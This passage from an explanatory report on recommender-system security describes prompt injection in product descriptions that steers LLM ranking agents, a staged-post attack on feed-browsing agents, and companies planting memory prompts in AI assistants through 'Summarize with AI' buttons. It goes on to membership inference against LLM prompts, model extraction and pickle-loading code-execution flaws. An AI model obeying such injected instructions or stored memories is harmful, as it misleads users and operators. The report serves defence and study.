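| AgentSEQ | 4% → 49% | 3% → 14% | 1% → 14% |

Each dataset had about 100 users, so 40% means about 40 people. For each user, the system ranked the product against nine others picked at random, so a random guess would have put it first 10% of the time. The smallest results are large increases from a very low starting rate, but they are not much better than guessing.

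Without the interference with memory, the 40% for CDs fell to 7%. As a defence, Yang and colleagues had a stronger language model paraphrase the descriptions, but the attack still worked, and on office products it worked better than before. They call the attack stealthy because the text is fairly predictable to a language model, but a human moderator would probably notice a product description containing orders to an agent.

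### The Like Trap

An attacker can also exploit an agent's history when the agent itself remembers nothing. Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, studied agents that browse a social media feed and like posts on a person's behalf. Most of the agents had no memory, but the platform kept a record of their likes. The test feed was an adapted version of OASIS, a social media simulator, and it scored posts like this:

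score = similarity to the user's profile × (1 + average similarity to the last five likes)

The attacker plants a chain of posts all at once. The first batch matches the profile closely, and each later batch matches it a little less. Suppose an ordinary post needs a similarity of 0.80 to get onto the shortlist, and a post from the last batch has only 0.68, which is too low at first. If the agent has just liked five posts almost identical to it, its score rises to 0.68 × 2 = 1.36. Under the paper's assumptions, the ordinary post has a similarity of about 0.54 to those likes, so it scores 0.80 × 1.54 = 1.23 and ranks lower.

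This works only if the attacker knows the user's profile and the platform favours posts that resemble past likes. The first batch must be good enough to get recommended without help, and the agent must like some of it. Each step must be small enough for likes on one batch to lift the next. The chain also has a limit. With a cutoff of 0.80, a post with a similarity below about 0.59 can't be recommended even with the most helpful likes.

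In tests with six language models, the last batch took 179 to 247 rounds on average to first fill half of a ten-post feed. Of 200 planted posts, 48 to 68 reached the shortlist even though their match with the profile was too weak to get them there by itself. The planted posts also took up much of the feed of OpenClaw, an agent that people can use to run real accounts, but this feed was simulated too.

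The simulation favoured the attacker. It included only 2,000 ordinary posts and no other users, and popularity and age did not affect the score. On a platform like X, the attacker would compete with far more posts that suit the profile. The chain wasn't always necessary, since the last batch alone reached 40 of the 50 simulated users. Telling the agent to look for variety weakened the attack considerably, and the agent's owner can do that without the platform's help.

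### Planting preferences in assistants

Companies already try to influence the memory of AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts designed to do this, from 31 companies. The prompts were typically embedded in a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a ready-made request to provide a summary and remember the company as a trusted source.

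All of these companies were real businesses, and free tools for making such buttons are easy to find. Microsoft counted attempts, but did not measure how many worked or whether anybody bought something as a result. It reports that success varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported behaviours no longer occur in its own assistant, Copilot.

The tea shop's model infers taste from thousands of logged actions, so one false record hardly matters, but enough of them can affect every customer. An assistant like this may take one remembered sentence as its user's own stated preference. The sentence affects only that user, and it works without retraining. It is also easier to remove, because many assistants let users see and delete stored memories. But a user has to suspect something before she looks, and by then she may have forgotten the button.

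### What a defender can do

The operator of a language-model ranker can mark sellers' text as material to judge and train the model not to obey instructions in it. A filter can also look for injected instructions before the ranker reads the text. Yin and colleagues found that no ready-made defence worked against all seven attacks, but a small filter they trained on examples reached an F1 score of 97.3%, a measure that accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms. As with detecting fake accounts, even a low rate of false alarms would affect many honest sellers. A filter for injected instructions also has nothing to detect in the persuasive copy in *GEO-Bench*, which contains no such instructions.

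It would help if assistants asked the user before saving any memory that came from a link or web page. This would interrupt people occasionally, but far less often than a check on every answer.

It is safer to limit how much a seller's text can matter, whatever it contains. Wang and colleagues score a new video from its frames, after blurring any text in them, and let the cover and title change that score by no more than a fixed amount, γ:

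|score with cover and title − score from the video alone| ≤ γ

With γ at 0.02, the attack gained 5.4 points, compared with 29.2 on an undefended model that used the cover, title and frames together. The limit holds for every possible caption. With the defence, overall ranking quality stayed within 4% of the undefended system, and recommendations of new videos improved, though not on a second dataset.

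The adversarial training from *Band Together*, which teaches a model to withstand altered content, did worse in the same tests. It cut the gain only to 16.5 points and lowered ranking quality by 13%. Training can also hurt honest creators. One version taught the model to mark down edited videos in general, and a creator who merely repeated the title on the cover lost up to 40 points.

Limiting the cover and title doesn't stop creators from manipulating the video itself. A creator who replaced half of his video with popular footage still gained about 24 points. The tea shop has a harder problem because the seller writes the whole product page, which has no equivalent of the video. The shop could rank new products only on facts such as price, size and material, which leave less room for manipulation. But a seller can lie about those too, and an honest potter would lose the chance to explain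 why her teapot pours well.

Once customers have seen an item, the shop can compare its content with their behaviour. If the encoder places the grinder among the teas but tea drinkers keep scrolling past it, the shop should give more weight to their behaviour. This doesn't help until the item has been shown a few hundred times, and attackers can use fake profiles to supply the missing clicks. Checking whether the photo matches the description is less useful, because attackers can change both. *VENOMREC* (2026) measures whether an altered image and its altered text still match, because a matching pair will pass this kind of check.

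Liu and Larson suggest not letting merchants change a product's photo once it has started to attract interactions. This protects established items, and it would also stop a seller from replacing a popular product's photo with one of a different product to inherit its interaction history. Honest sellers would need a way to correct mistakes, and the rule doesn't address photos that were manipulated before they were first uploaded.

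Large platforms can't have people look at every upload, but they can require a review before an item reaches a wide audience. The tea shop might show a new product 500 times, then have somebody check it before showing it further. The reviewer should see exactly the input the model receives, including any text that the page hides from customers. Good new products would also wait for this check, so the shop needs enough reviewers to keep the delay short. A reviewer would almost certainly catch a description that contains instructions for an agent, but would probably let the photo with the jeans through.

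## What can recommendations reveal about users and the model?

A recommender can leak private information without a break-in, because it uses individuals' private activity to calculate what it shows everyone. The clearest demonstration is still *You Might Also Like* (2011), by Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues. They started with a few items they knew a person had, for example from public reviews, and watched each item's public list of related items, without creating accounts or clicking on anything. If the same new item appeared or rose on many of those lists at about the same time, they inferred that the person had just acquired it.

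### One purchase, seen from outside

Suppose every product page in the tea shop has a list headed "Customers who bought this also bought", and Mira has reviewed four products under her own name. Her employer reads the lists for those four products on Monday and again on Tuesday.

| Product Mira reviewed | Pregnancy tea's place on Monday | Place on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Smoked-plum tea | Not listed | 17th |
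| Iron trivet | 15th | 9th |
| Left-handed ladle | Not listed | 12th |
| Best-selling teapot | 64th | 64th |

The teapot has thousands of buyers, so one more purchase doesn't change its list. The other three products are obscure. Most items near the bottom of their lists share only one or two buyers with them, so a single purchase can move an item several places.

If each obscure product has 20 buyers among the shop's 20,000 customers, and people choose the products independently, the expected number of customers who own all three by chance is 20,000 × 0.001³, or 0.00002. The employer concludes that Mira bought pregnancy tea.

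He could be wrong. The shop may sell the three products as a gift set, in which case many people own all three, or Mira might have bought the tea for her sister. But as Calandrino and colleagues point out, being able to deny something doesn't help much against someone who acts on suspicion or prejudice.

### How well it worked

| Service | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hunch (personal questions) | 5 volunteers | Inferred a third of the hidden answers with no errors |
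| LibraryThing (books) | 3 very active users | 58 inferences per person with 50% correct, or 6 with 90% correct |
| Last.fm (music) | 9 users | For one user, 2,612 inferences with 21% correct, or 10 with 70% correct |
| Amazon | 999 reviewers | Accuracy unknown |

These samples are small, and the Amazon result is little more than an illustration. The team couldn't see purchases there, so it could confirm an inference only when the customer later reviewed the product, and it describes three such cases.

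In a simulation with 10,000 Netflix users, the attacker knew half of each person's film ratings and targeted people with at least 100 known ratings. At 90% accuracy, the attacker could infer 4.5% of the ratings these people made in a month. The method worked best on obscure items, which are sometimes the ones people most want to keep private.

This differs from predicting what someone like Mira would probably buy. In a test with simulated Hunch users, the method got 74% of answers right, while a predictor given the same statistics got 34%.

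An attacker can also use fake accounts to infer what someone has bought. Some older recommenders find the few users most similar to a customer and recommend what those users bought. If an attacker knows eight items that Mira has, he can add them to the histories of several fake accounts. Each fake account's closest matches are then Mira and the other fake accounts, so any new item recommended to it probably comes from her history. A model that learns embeddings from thousands of people is unlikely to expose one person this directly.

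### What the attacker has to see

Later research mostly studies three other threats, which need different kinds of access.

| Threat | What the attacker learns | What he must see |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether a particular person's data went into a model or prompt | That person's history and the system's recommendations |
| Attribute inference | Something the person didn't disclose, such as age or politics | The person's embedding, or a list of what they liked |
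| Model extraction | How the model behaves | Its answers to many queries |

STRIDE puts all three under information disclosure, while LINDDUN, a checklist for privacy threats, divides them more finely.

### Was this person's data used?

The harm from membership inference depends on what membership reveals about a person. Learning that Mira's data helped train a tea recommender is fairly harmless, but learning the same about a recommender for people with a particular illness could reveal a diagnosis. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems*, a survey by He, Chen and colleagues (2025), distinguishes tests for a whole user from tests for a single interaction. Tests for a single interaction can reveal more, because the interaction might be the purchase of a specific medicine.

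A basic attack averages the embeddings of the items in a person's history, averages those of the items recommended to them, and measures the distance between the two averages. A short distance suggests that the model learned from that history. However, earlier studies often treated every non-member as a new user with no history, according to *Reference Recommendation based Membership Inference Attack against Hybrid-based Recommender Systems* (Chi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Those users received best-sellers, so the attack only had to distinguish best-sellers from personal recommendations. Real non-members include people with long histories who opted out of data collection.

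Chi and colleagues therefore make a second query with only the person's attributes, such as age, and use the answer as a reference:

membership score = distance from recommendations to history / distance from recommendations to reference

The attacker classes anyone with a score below 1 as a member. If Mira's recommendations are at a distance of 0.3 from her history and 0.6 from what the shop recommends to any woman of her age, her score is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, so the attacker infers that the model learned from her data.

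Language models create another place to look. Some recommenders put a few customers' histories into the prompt as worked examples. In *Membership Inference Attacks on LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025), He, Gu and colleagues test whether an outsider can tell whose histories these are. Their attacker already knows the target's history and can send text to the system and read its recommendations. He can try three things:

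- ask the model whether it has seen this person
- send the person's history and count how many of its items the model repeats
- send an altered history and check whether the recommendations stay much the same, as they tend to if the original is in the prompt

An early version of the paper reports results as an "advantage", which is 2 × (accuracy − 0.5). The direct question had an advantage above 99% against Llama 3 8B. The altered history had an advantage above 70% against Llama 2 7B on film data, which is an accuracy of more than 85%. In the current version, Llama 4 and GPT-OSS seem more vulnerable than older models to the repetition and altered-history attacks. An instruction in the prompt stopped the direct-question attack, but neither instructions nor an output filter reliably stopped the other two.

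The attacker learns only that the tea shop used Mira's history, because he already needed the history itself to carry out the attack. Mira herself may have the most use for this attack, since she could check whether the shop respected her opt-out.

### Why accuracy alone misleads

The prompt study used 100 pairs of one member and one non-member, so half of the people tested were members. Members are usually a smaller share of the people a real attacker tests, so the attacker has the same problem with false alarms as the shop's fake-account detector.

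Suppose he tests 1,000 people, of whom 1% are members, and his test finds 90% of members with 10% false alarms.

| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 10 | 990 |
| People flagged | 9 | 99 |

Only 9 of the 108 people he flags, about 8%, are members. The test is 90% accurate overall, but he could reach 99% by calling everyone a non-member. If a prompt contained five of the shop's 20,000 customers, only about one in every 450 people the same test flagged would be in the prompt.

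In their survey, He and colleagues recommend reporting how many members a test finds when its false-alarm rate is 1% or 0.1%. In the example above, a test that found only 20% of members at a 0.1% false-alarm rate would flag two members and about one non-member, so it would be far more useful to an attacker. The prompt study charts results at low false-alarm rates and describes them as remarkable. But with 100 non-members, a single false alarm is a rate of 1%, so the test can't measure rates between 0 and 1%.

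If a shop trains its model on data from nearly all of its customers, a positive result is usually right, but the attacker could have guessed that Mira's data was included from knowing that she shops there.

### Guessing what people never said

A model can learn a user's gender or age without being given it, because both influence what people choose. *RAID* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of this information user embeddings contain. The attacker has the embeddings and knows the gender or age group of 80% of the users, trains a small neural network on those users, and applies it to the other 20%.

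The attacker's score is balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each group, so guessing scores 50% for two groups even if most users are men. On MovieLens film data, the attacker scored 70 to 75% for gender, depending on the recommender, and 57 to 62% for three age groups, where guessing scores 33%. On one of the music datasets, the attacker predicted age no better than guessing. In further tests on the film data, knowing the attributes of 40% of users was enough for an effective attack.

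The defence, also called RAID, first trains the recommender normally. It then calculates a compromise between the groups' embedding distributions and pulls each group's embeddings towards it while continuing to train on recommendations. Men's and women's embeddings end up in the same region, so the attacker can't separate them.

On MovieLens, this left the attacker no better than chance at inferring gender. On the largest music dataset, the attacker still scored 64% against one of the three recommenders. It also lowered the hit rate, here the share of users whose held-out item appears near the top of their list, by an average of 6.4%.

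Adding noise to the finished embeddings worked much worse, with an average fall of 58.5%. In one case, noise cut the top-10 hit rate from 10.6% to 1.5%, and the attacker still identified gender 73% of the time. Another defence, which trains the recommender against a simulated attacker, once raised the real attacker's score from 72% to 98%.

RAID requires the operator to know the attribute it wants to hide. A shop that wanted to hide pregnancy would first need a list of its pregnant customers. The defence also protects only the embeddings, so anyone who can read people's public likes can train a similar classifier on those.

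### Copying the model

For model extraction, the attacker needs no information about real users. *LLM4MEA* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to act as a customer. The language model picks an item from the recommendations, the item is added to its history, and the recommender returns a new list, from which it picks again. To keep the language model's preferences consistent, the program has it summarise them early on. To reduce computation, the program shows it only the beginning and end of a long history.

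A customer who picks only recommended items never sees much of the catalogue, so the attacker adds histories made of random items until they cover about 90% of it. Later picks increasingly repeat earlier ones, so this takes about 2.3 random picks per product, or about 6,900 for a shop with 3,000 products. Finally, the attacker trains a surrogate model to rank items in the same order as the lists he collected.

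In tests on Amazon beauty products, Amazon games and Steam games, one attack produced significantly better copies of the recommender than two earlier methods that relied on random choices. But the recommender returned 100 items per query, far more than most shops show in a row of recommendations.

A copied model has some value to a competitor, who gets the benefit of years of customer behaviour without collecting the data. *Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems* (2026) treats extraction as theft of intellectual property and argues for watermarks that persist in a copied model. A watermark could help the owner prove the theft, but it wouldn't prevent it. The copy goes out of date as products and tastes change, so the competitor would have to keep querying the original to refresh it.

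*Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (2021) reports that a manipulator can use a copy of the model to plan data poisoning. *Defense Against Model Extraction Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2023) calls extraction a universal attack because the copy helps with almost any other kind of attack. A copy that is roughly right about kettles is enough for the kettle seller, even if it is inaccurate about other products.

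A published model, such as the small one X released, saves the attacker part of this work. He can query it as often as he likes without appearing in the operator's logs. He still has to check that his results also hold for the live model.

Publication can also affect users. If the file contains embeddings of real people, anyone who downloads it has most of what the attacker in *RAID* needs. The operator should check for these embeddings before release, because it can't recall the file afterwards.

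### How realistic are these attackers?

| Study | What the attacker is given | Could an outsider get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Calandrino and colleagues | Public lists and part of a person's history | Yes, for people who post reviews |
| Chi and colleagues | A person's history, attributes and recommendations, plus data covering every item | Rarely all of it |
| He and colleagues (prompts) | A person's history and text access to the recommender | The access, yes; the history, sometimes |
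| Feng and colleagues | User embeddings, and the attributes of most users | Only from a leak, an insider or a published file |
| Zhao and colleagues | Item titles and long lists for many histories | Mostly, if the operator doesn't limit queries |

Only one of these five attackers relies entirely on things that any visitor can find, though the one in *LLM4MEA* comes fairly close. Chi and colleagues' attacker needs to see Mira's recommendations, which normally only Mira sees.

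*Membership Inference Attack against Large Language Model-based Recommendation Systems* (2025) assumes its attacker has 5% of the data used to fine-tune the model. If the tea shop trained on 16,000 customers, the attacker would already have 800 complete histories.

The less realistic studies are still relevant to operators, since employees and business partners may have the access they assume. The studies are also useful for testing a model before release, when the operator can simulate an attacker with full knowledge of it.

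### What the defences cost

*Coarser outputs* are the easiest defence to try. If the tea shop had cut its lists to eight products, the employer would have seen no change on any of the four pages. The survey notes that lists of ten or fewer often give a weak signal of membership. Customers discover fewer products from shorter lists, but Calandrino and colleagues didn't measure this effect. Short lists slow extraction but don't stop it, because the attacker can request more of them.

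*Delayed updates* mix one person's actions with other people's. Last.fm normally updated its lists about once a month, but during the experiment it updated them only once, after about four months, which is probably a large part of why the results there were poor. A company like ByteDance, which gained a lot from continuous training, would lose a lot by delaying every update. Calandrino and colleagues suggest delaying updates only to the lists for unpopular items, perhaps making just a few a year. The shop would then be slow to notice when an obscure tea suddenly became popular.

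*Query limits* work best against attacks that need many queries. Hunch allowed 5,000 queries a day per developer key, but the attack on it needed only 500 to 2,500 a day for each target. An attacker could also easily get more keys. Mira's employer needed just four page views a day, which no sensible limit would block. Extraction needs many more queries, so a limit should at least make it slower and more expensive.

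*Differential privacy* is the only one of these defences with a mathematical guarantee. It adds random noise so that the result would be almost as likely if any one record were missing. A number called ε (epsilon) sets how close "almost" is, and a smaller ε means more privacy. Leaving out a tiny correction term, the guarantee limits every possible membership test:

share of members found ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate

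With ε = 1, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate can find at most 2.7% of members. With ε = 8, the limit is 2,981%, which is above 100% and so guarantees nothing at that false-alarm rate.

The noise can do a lot of damage to recommendations. The survey collects these figures:

| Defence | Reduction in the attack | Loss in recommendation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added on users' devices | Up to 67% | 65% |
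| Noise in a central system | 40% | 90% |
| Training that makes members and non-members look alike | Up to 37.8% | Up to 12.7% |

The figures come from different systems and attacks, so they aren't directly comparable, but a loss of 65% or 90% would be unacceptable to almost any business. The device figure is also discouraging for federated learning. The survey describes tests by Yuan and colleagues in which a server that received only the changes sent by people's phones could infer users' interactions with over 90% accuracy. The attack needed some of the training settings, which the company running the server would normally have.

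Differential privacy is even harder to provide for lists that keep changing, because each update reveals a little more. In 2011, Calandrino and colleagues considered it an open problem to build a differentially private recommender that updates continuously.

A simpler option is for the tea shop to leave its most sensitive products out of the "also bought" lists. It would lose a few sales of pregnancy tea. Someone would also have to decide which products count as sensitive, and would sometimes miss one, since a purchase can be revealing for reasons the shop doesn't know about.

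## How can the training pipeline itself be compromised?

The outside attackers described so far mostly used features open to everyone, such as accounts, upload forms and recommendation lists. An attacker who can change the code, files or settings behind the recommender needs none of these. The attacker might be an outsider who gets the operator to load a harmful file, or an employee whose job already gives them access.

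Suppose the tea shop built its recommender with Merlin, a set of tools whose code NVIDIA publishes. NVTabular prepares the data for training, Transformers4Rec trains a model that predicts a customer's next choice from their most recent ones, and Triton Inference Server runs the finished model. In *CVE-2025-23298*, Girnus (2025) describes Transformers4Rec as widely used by online shops and content platforms.

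### From the suppliers to the live service

This table follows the shop's model from its suppliers to the "For you" row. The checks are ones a small company might have.

| Step | Who can write | What the shop checks | What a compromise would reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data feeds | Sellers, data suppliers, the import script | Format, missing fields | Every product in the feed |
| Preprocessing | Data engineers, authors of the libraries they use | Code review, number of rows | All later models, and live requests that use the same code |
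| Pretrained encoders | The outside publisher, or a thief with the publisher's password | File name, sometimes a hash | Every product's embedding, and the machine that loads the file |
| Training jobs | Engineers, interns, anyone else with access to the shared machines | Whether the job finishes, training loss | The next model, and other people's jobs |
| Checkpoint store | Training jobs, engineers | Access rights | The live service, and any job that resumes from the file |
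| Search index | The nightly indexing job | Size, search speed | Which products get past retrieval |
| Deployment | Release engineers, the release script | Accuracy on test data | All customers at once |
| Score settings | Engineers, product managers | Sometimes a colleague's approval | The order of every row |

The search index is easy to overlook. In the earlier example, moving the coffee grinder's embedding towards tea took clicks from many accounts. Someone who can write to the index can overwrite the embedding there directly. This leaves the checkpoint unchanged, so its hash still matches and the model still passes its accuracy test. The next nightly rebuild would remove the change, unless the attacker had also altered the indexing job.

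A change to preprocessing lasts longer because it affects every model the shop trains until somebody finds it. It can also look harmless. For example, a rule that drops very short visits as accidental clicks might remove most of the evidence that people dislike a certain seller's products.

Training jobs are the most useful place for an attacker to run code. A job has to read the interaction log and write to the checkpoint store, so any code running inside it can usually do both.

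### Why loading a file can run code

Transformers4Rec loads checkpoints with PyTorch, a machine-learning library that relies on pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A checkpoint is mostly long lists of numbers, which a program can read safely, but a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object.

An object can define a method called `__reduce__`, which names a function and the values to pass to it. Python calls that function when a program loads the file. In a legitimate file, the function might create a table and fill it with the saved numbers, but in a malicious file it can run commands on the computer. Girnus explains that pickle allows this deliberately, so that complex objects can control how Python saves and restores them.

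The command runs while the file is loading, so testing the finished model comes too late to stop it. The rest of the file can also be a good model, in which case the shop would see nothing wrong with its recommendations.

### CVE-2025-23298

Girnus's team at the Zero Day Initiative, Trend Micro's vulnerability research programme, found a flaw (CVE-2025-23298) in the Transformers4Rec function `load_model_trainer_states_from_checkpoint`, which restores a model when training resumes or when the operator deploys it. The function called PyTorch's `torch.load()` without any safety settings. The team made a checkpoint containing a command, and the command ran before the function had loaded any of the model's weights.

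To exploit it, an attacker has to get his file to that function, which he can't do by sending a request to the shop's website. He could publish a model that one of the shop's engineers downloads, or get write access to the checkpoint store. His code then has the same rights as the program that loaded the file. Girnus describes the result as code execution with root privileges, which means full control of the machine. He considers automated pipelines especially exposed because they load new models without anyone looking at them.

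NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) for August lists the flaw with a severity score of 7.8 out of 10. The Zero Day Initiative reported the flaw on 22 May 2025, and the public announcement followed on 13 August. The fix, code change b7eaea5, replaced the unsafe call with a loader that rebuilds only objects from an approved list of classes. According to heise online's *Nvidia plugs security holes in AI software*, NVIDIA's bulletins that month described what attackers could do but gave no details of the flaws, so Girnus's account is much more useful to defenders.

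### The flaws that followed

NVIDIA has since announced at least six more flaws in the two tools.

| Announced | Identifier | Tool and part | Score | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | CVE-2025-23298 | Transformers4Rec, checkpoint loading | 7.8 | b7eaea5 |
| December 2025 | CVE-2025-33213 | Transformers4Rec, Trainer | 8.8 | 876f19e |
| December 2025 | CVE-2025-33214 | NVTabular, Workflow | 8.8 | 5dd11f4 |
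| January 2026 | CVE-2025-33233 | Transformers4Rec, part not stated | 7.8 | 27ddd49 |
| May 2026 | CVE-2026-24162 | Transformers4Rec, `Model.load` | 7.8 | Code from 11 March 2026 |
| June 2026 | CVE-2026-24237 | NVTabular, part not stated | 7.8 | 08e0633 |
| July 2026 | CVE-2026-24232 | Transformers4Rec, part not stated | 4.3 | Probably 41b14d7 |

Both December flaws involve *deserialization*, or rebuilding objects from a file. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) for that month gives the fixes and score, and Red Hot Cyber identifies the parts. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2026) for January describes the next flaw as code injection. The cause may still be the same, because some databases also filed the August 2025 flaw under code injection.

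The May flaw appears in two public records, so a team could mistake it for two flaws. NVIDIA's *CVE-2026-24162* (2026) doesn't name the faulty function. Zero Day Initiative's 9 June advisory, *NVIDIA Transformers4Rec Model.load Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), names it and links to the same NVIDIA bulletin.

NVIDIA's entry lists all code before 11 March as affected, so the fix was probably public from that day. The announcement came eleven weeks later. Anyone reading the code changes in the meantime could have worked out the flaw before most users knew they needed to update.

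*CVE-2026-24237* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the June flaw's score, and NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2026) for June gives the fix. A July advisory, Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA NVTabular Pickle File Parsing Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution* (2026), has no CVE number, so it is unclear whether it concerns the same flaw. A researcher reported the flaw in the July advisory to NVIDIA on 14 April, but INCIBE lists only code from before 12 March as vulnerable to the June flaw. This suggests a separate flaw, unless he was testing an older copy.

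As with the earlier entries, the description of the newest one in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24232* (2026) lists code execution, data tampering and information disclosure as possible effects. But its score of 4.3 reflects only a slight loss of availability and no harm to confidentiality or integrity, so either the description or the score must be wrong. A team that fixes flaws in order of score could leave this one for months, so it would be safer to treat it like the rest until NVIDIA explains the difference. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-24232* (2026) lists no fix, but it lists only code before commit 41b14d7 as affected.

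### Has anyone exploited them?

There is no public evidence of a real attack through these flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA marked exploitation of the May flaw as "none". As of 3 December 2026, OffSeq had found no public attack code, no attack traffic and no reports of exploitation for the July flaw.

This is only mildly reassuring. CISA made its entry on the day the flaw was announced, so it can't cover anything later. OffSeq's sensors detect attack traffic, but an engineer's download of a harmful checkpoint looks like any other download. OffSeq warns that a lack of evidence doesn't prove safety.

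### One kind of flaw, again and again

At least six of the seven flaws come from the same mistake: a program rebuilds objects from a file that it has no reason to trust. A single fix is not enough, because each function that loads a pickle file needs its own protection, and a new or forgotten function brings the problem back. NVIDIA's August fix was in the code for the Trainer, the part of Transformers4Rec that runs training. By December another flaw had turned up in the same component, and one in `Model.load` followed five months later.

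Some of this is probably because other researchers learned where to look from the first report. The Zero Day Initiative credits two people with the 2026 discoveries it published. But researchers could find these flaws only because the tools were still loading files unsafely.

Girnus concludes that the machine-learning community should consider giving up pickle. This is easier for a model than for preprocessing, because a saved NVTabular workflow can contain functions that the shop's engineers wrote, and a format that stores only numbers cannot store them. A list of approved classes is a reasonable compromise, but every class on it must be safe to rebuild with values that an attacker chose.

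### ByteDance and the intern

An insider may already have permission to run code on the training machines, so he doesn't need a flaw in Merlin. One example is the case of Tian Keyu, an intern whom ByteDance dismissed in August 2024. The case involved an internal research project, not TikTok's live recommender.

A notice to ByteDance's staff alleged that an intern wrote and altered code to attack his team's training jobs in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources, according to MARKETING-INTERACTIVE's *ByteDance sues former intern for US$1.1m over code attack on model training*. Posts on Chinese social media claimed that the sabotage hit 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) reports that ByteDance called these claims "seriously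 exaggerated" and said there was no effect on its online business, commercial projects or large models.

The company then sued him in a Beijing court, seeking 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) covers the filing. Legal experts cited by TechNode thought the sum was in line with direct losses such as wasted computing power.

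Tian's account has been disputed from the start. ByteDance insiders told a Chinese newspaper in 2024 that he had denied everything and blamed another intern. In a podcast in October 2026, he denied having blamed anyone. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) reports that he admitted stopping or freezing another intern's programs about five times in ten days, using a program that GPT wrote for him. He said he did this because the intern had been shutting down colleagues' jobs and their manager had done nothing. He rejected the word "poisoning" and said he had harmed nobody else's research.

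The court of first instance found that Tian had breached his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan. It rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology, as reported in 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). According to that article, he also forfeited his intern wages, whereas Tian described the 500,000 yuan as equal to those wages plus some of the company's legal costs. As of mid-October 2026, the judgment was unpublished and ByteDance's appeal was pending.

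A document signed by several former colleagues alleges much more extensive sabotage, carried out against two research projects over about four months. The alleged sabotage included changes to shared library code, a pretrained component and a checkpoint, which are three different steps in the table above. No court is known to have tested the claims, and Tian had not responded to them when these articles appeared.

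Each side has something to gain from its version, but a threat model doesn't depend on which is right. Even by Tian's own account, an intern repeatedly interrupted a colleague's training jobs before anyone stopped him. 凤凰网科技 sensibly concludes that teams sharing code and machines can't substitute trust for access limits and audits.

The colleagues also say that the sabotage looked like ordinary trouble with hardware, data or settings, and that Tian joined the team's meetings to find the cause. They eventually found altered code on one machine, whose login records showed only two users, the owner and Tian. If this is accurate, login records helped after weeks of debugging had failed. Sabotage of a recommender could be even harder to notice, because a job that favours one seller would still finish on time and produce a working model.

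### When staff choose what people see

Some employees have permission to change what a recommender shows. In January 2023, Forbes reported from internal documents that staff at TikTok and ByteDance could push a chosen video into people's feeds until it reached a set number of views, a practice they called "heating". Heated videos made up about 1 to 2% of daily views. Some employees had misused heating, for instance to promote a spouse's account. TikTok confirmed that it promotes some videos, and said this helps to vary what people see and introduce new artists.

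Staff can have legitimate reasons to promote a product. Suppose the tea shop's manager gives a new oolong 5,000 extra showings for a festival, and an employee uses the same switch to give his cousin's kettle 5,000. The system does the same thing in both cases. Only the reason and the approval differ, so the shop must record both to tell the two cases apart later. The record also protects the manager if a rival grower accuses her of taking a bribe.

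A useful audit trail for promoted products would record the product, who requested the promotion, who approved it, the reason, the number of times the product was shown and the end date. People who can promote products shouldn't be able to edit the audit trail. Changes to score weights need the same logging and editing restrictions.

The shop should also mark each promoted showing in the interaction log so that it can give the resulting clicks less weight. Otherwise the next model learns from the extra clicks on the kettle as if customers had come across it in the usual way. An investigator can also use the marks to check whether the shop caused a sudden rise in clicks before accusing a seller of buying them.

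### Which control protects which step

Girnus recommends safe file formats, signing, isolated loading and checks on where a model came from. The ByteDance case shows that controls on people are also needed.

| Control | Steps it protects | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Safe file format | Loading encoders and checkpoints | Harmful weights |
| Signed files | Checkpoint store, search index, deployment | A bad model that the shop signed itself |
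| Isolated loading | The machine that loads an outside file | A model that loads cleanly and ranks badly |
| Separated duties | Training code, deployment, score settings | Two people working together |
| Data lineage | Data feeds, preprocessing, training sets | Anything until somebody starts looking |

A safe format such as Safetensors stores a model's weights without executable code. It is probably the best first step for the tea shop, since it removes the pickle problem for model weights with little effort. If the shop still needs PyTorch's own format, it can load files with `weights_only=True`, the default in the latest version of PyTorch. Neither measure checks how the model behaves. The publisher of an image encoder could have trained it to place any photo with a certain small mark near the best-sellers, and the file would still load normally.

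A signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. If the deployment script refuses unsigned checkpoints, an attacker who replaces a file in the store cannot get it deployed. But if the training job holds the signing key, anyone who controls the job can sign any file. It is better to keep the key elsewhere and to sign a checkpoint only after it passes its tests. A signature on an outside encoder confirms the publisher's identity, but the shop still has to decide whether to trust the publisher.

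Isolated loading is for files that the shop can't get in a safe format. An engineer opens the file on a machine with no internet connection, no passwords and no access to the log, copies out the numbers, and saves them in a safe format for everyone else. She then wipes the machine. Any hidden command would still run, but it would have little to steal or damage.

Separation of duties means that nobody can both make a change and approve it. This would apply to an intern who edits a shared library and to a manager who raises a score weight. The control doesn't cover what Tian admitted doing, because interrupting a running job involves no release to approve. To prevent that, the operator has to stop people from interfering with each other's jobs, and give a few administrators a logged way to intervene when a job is stuck.

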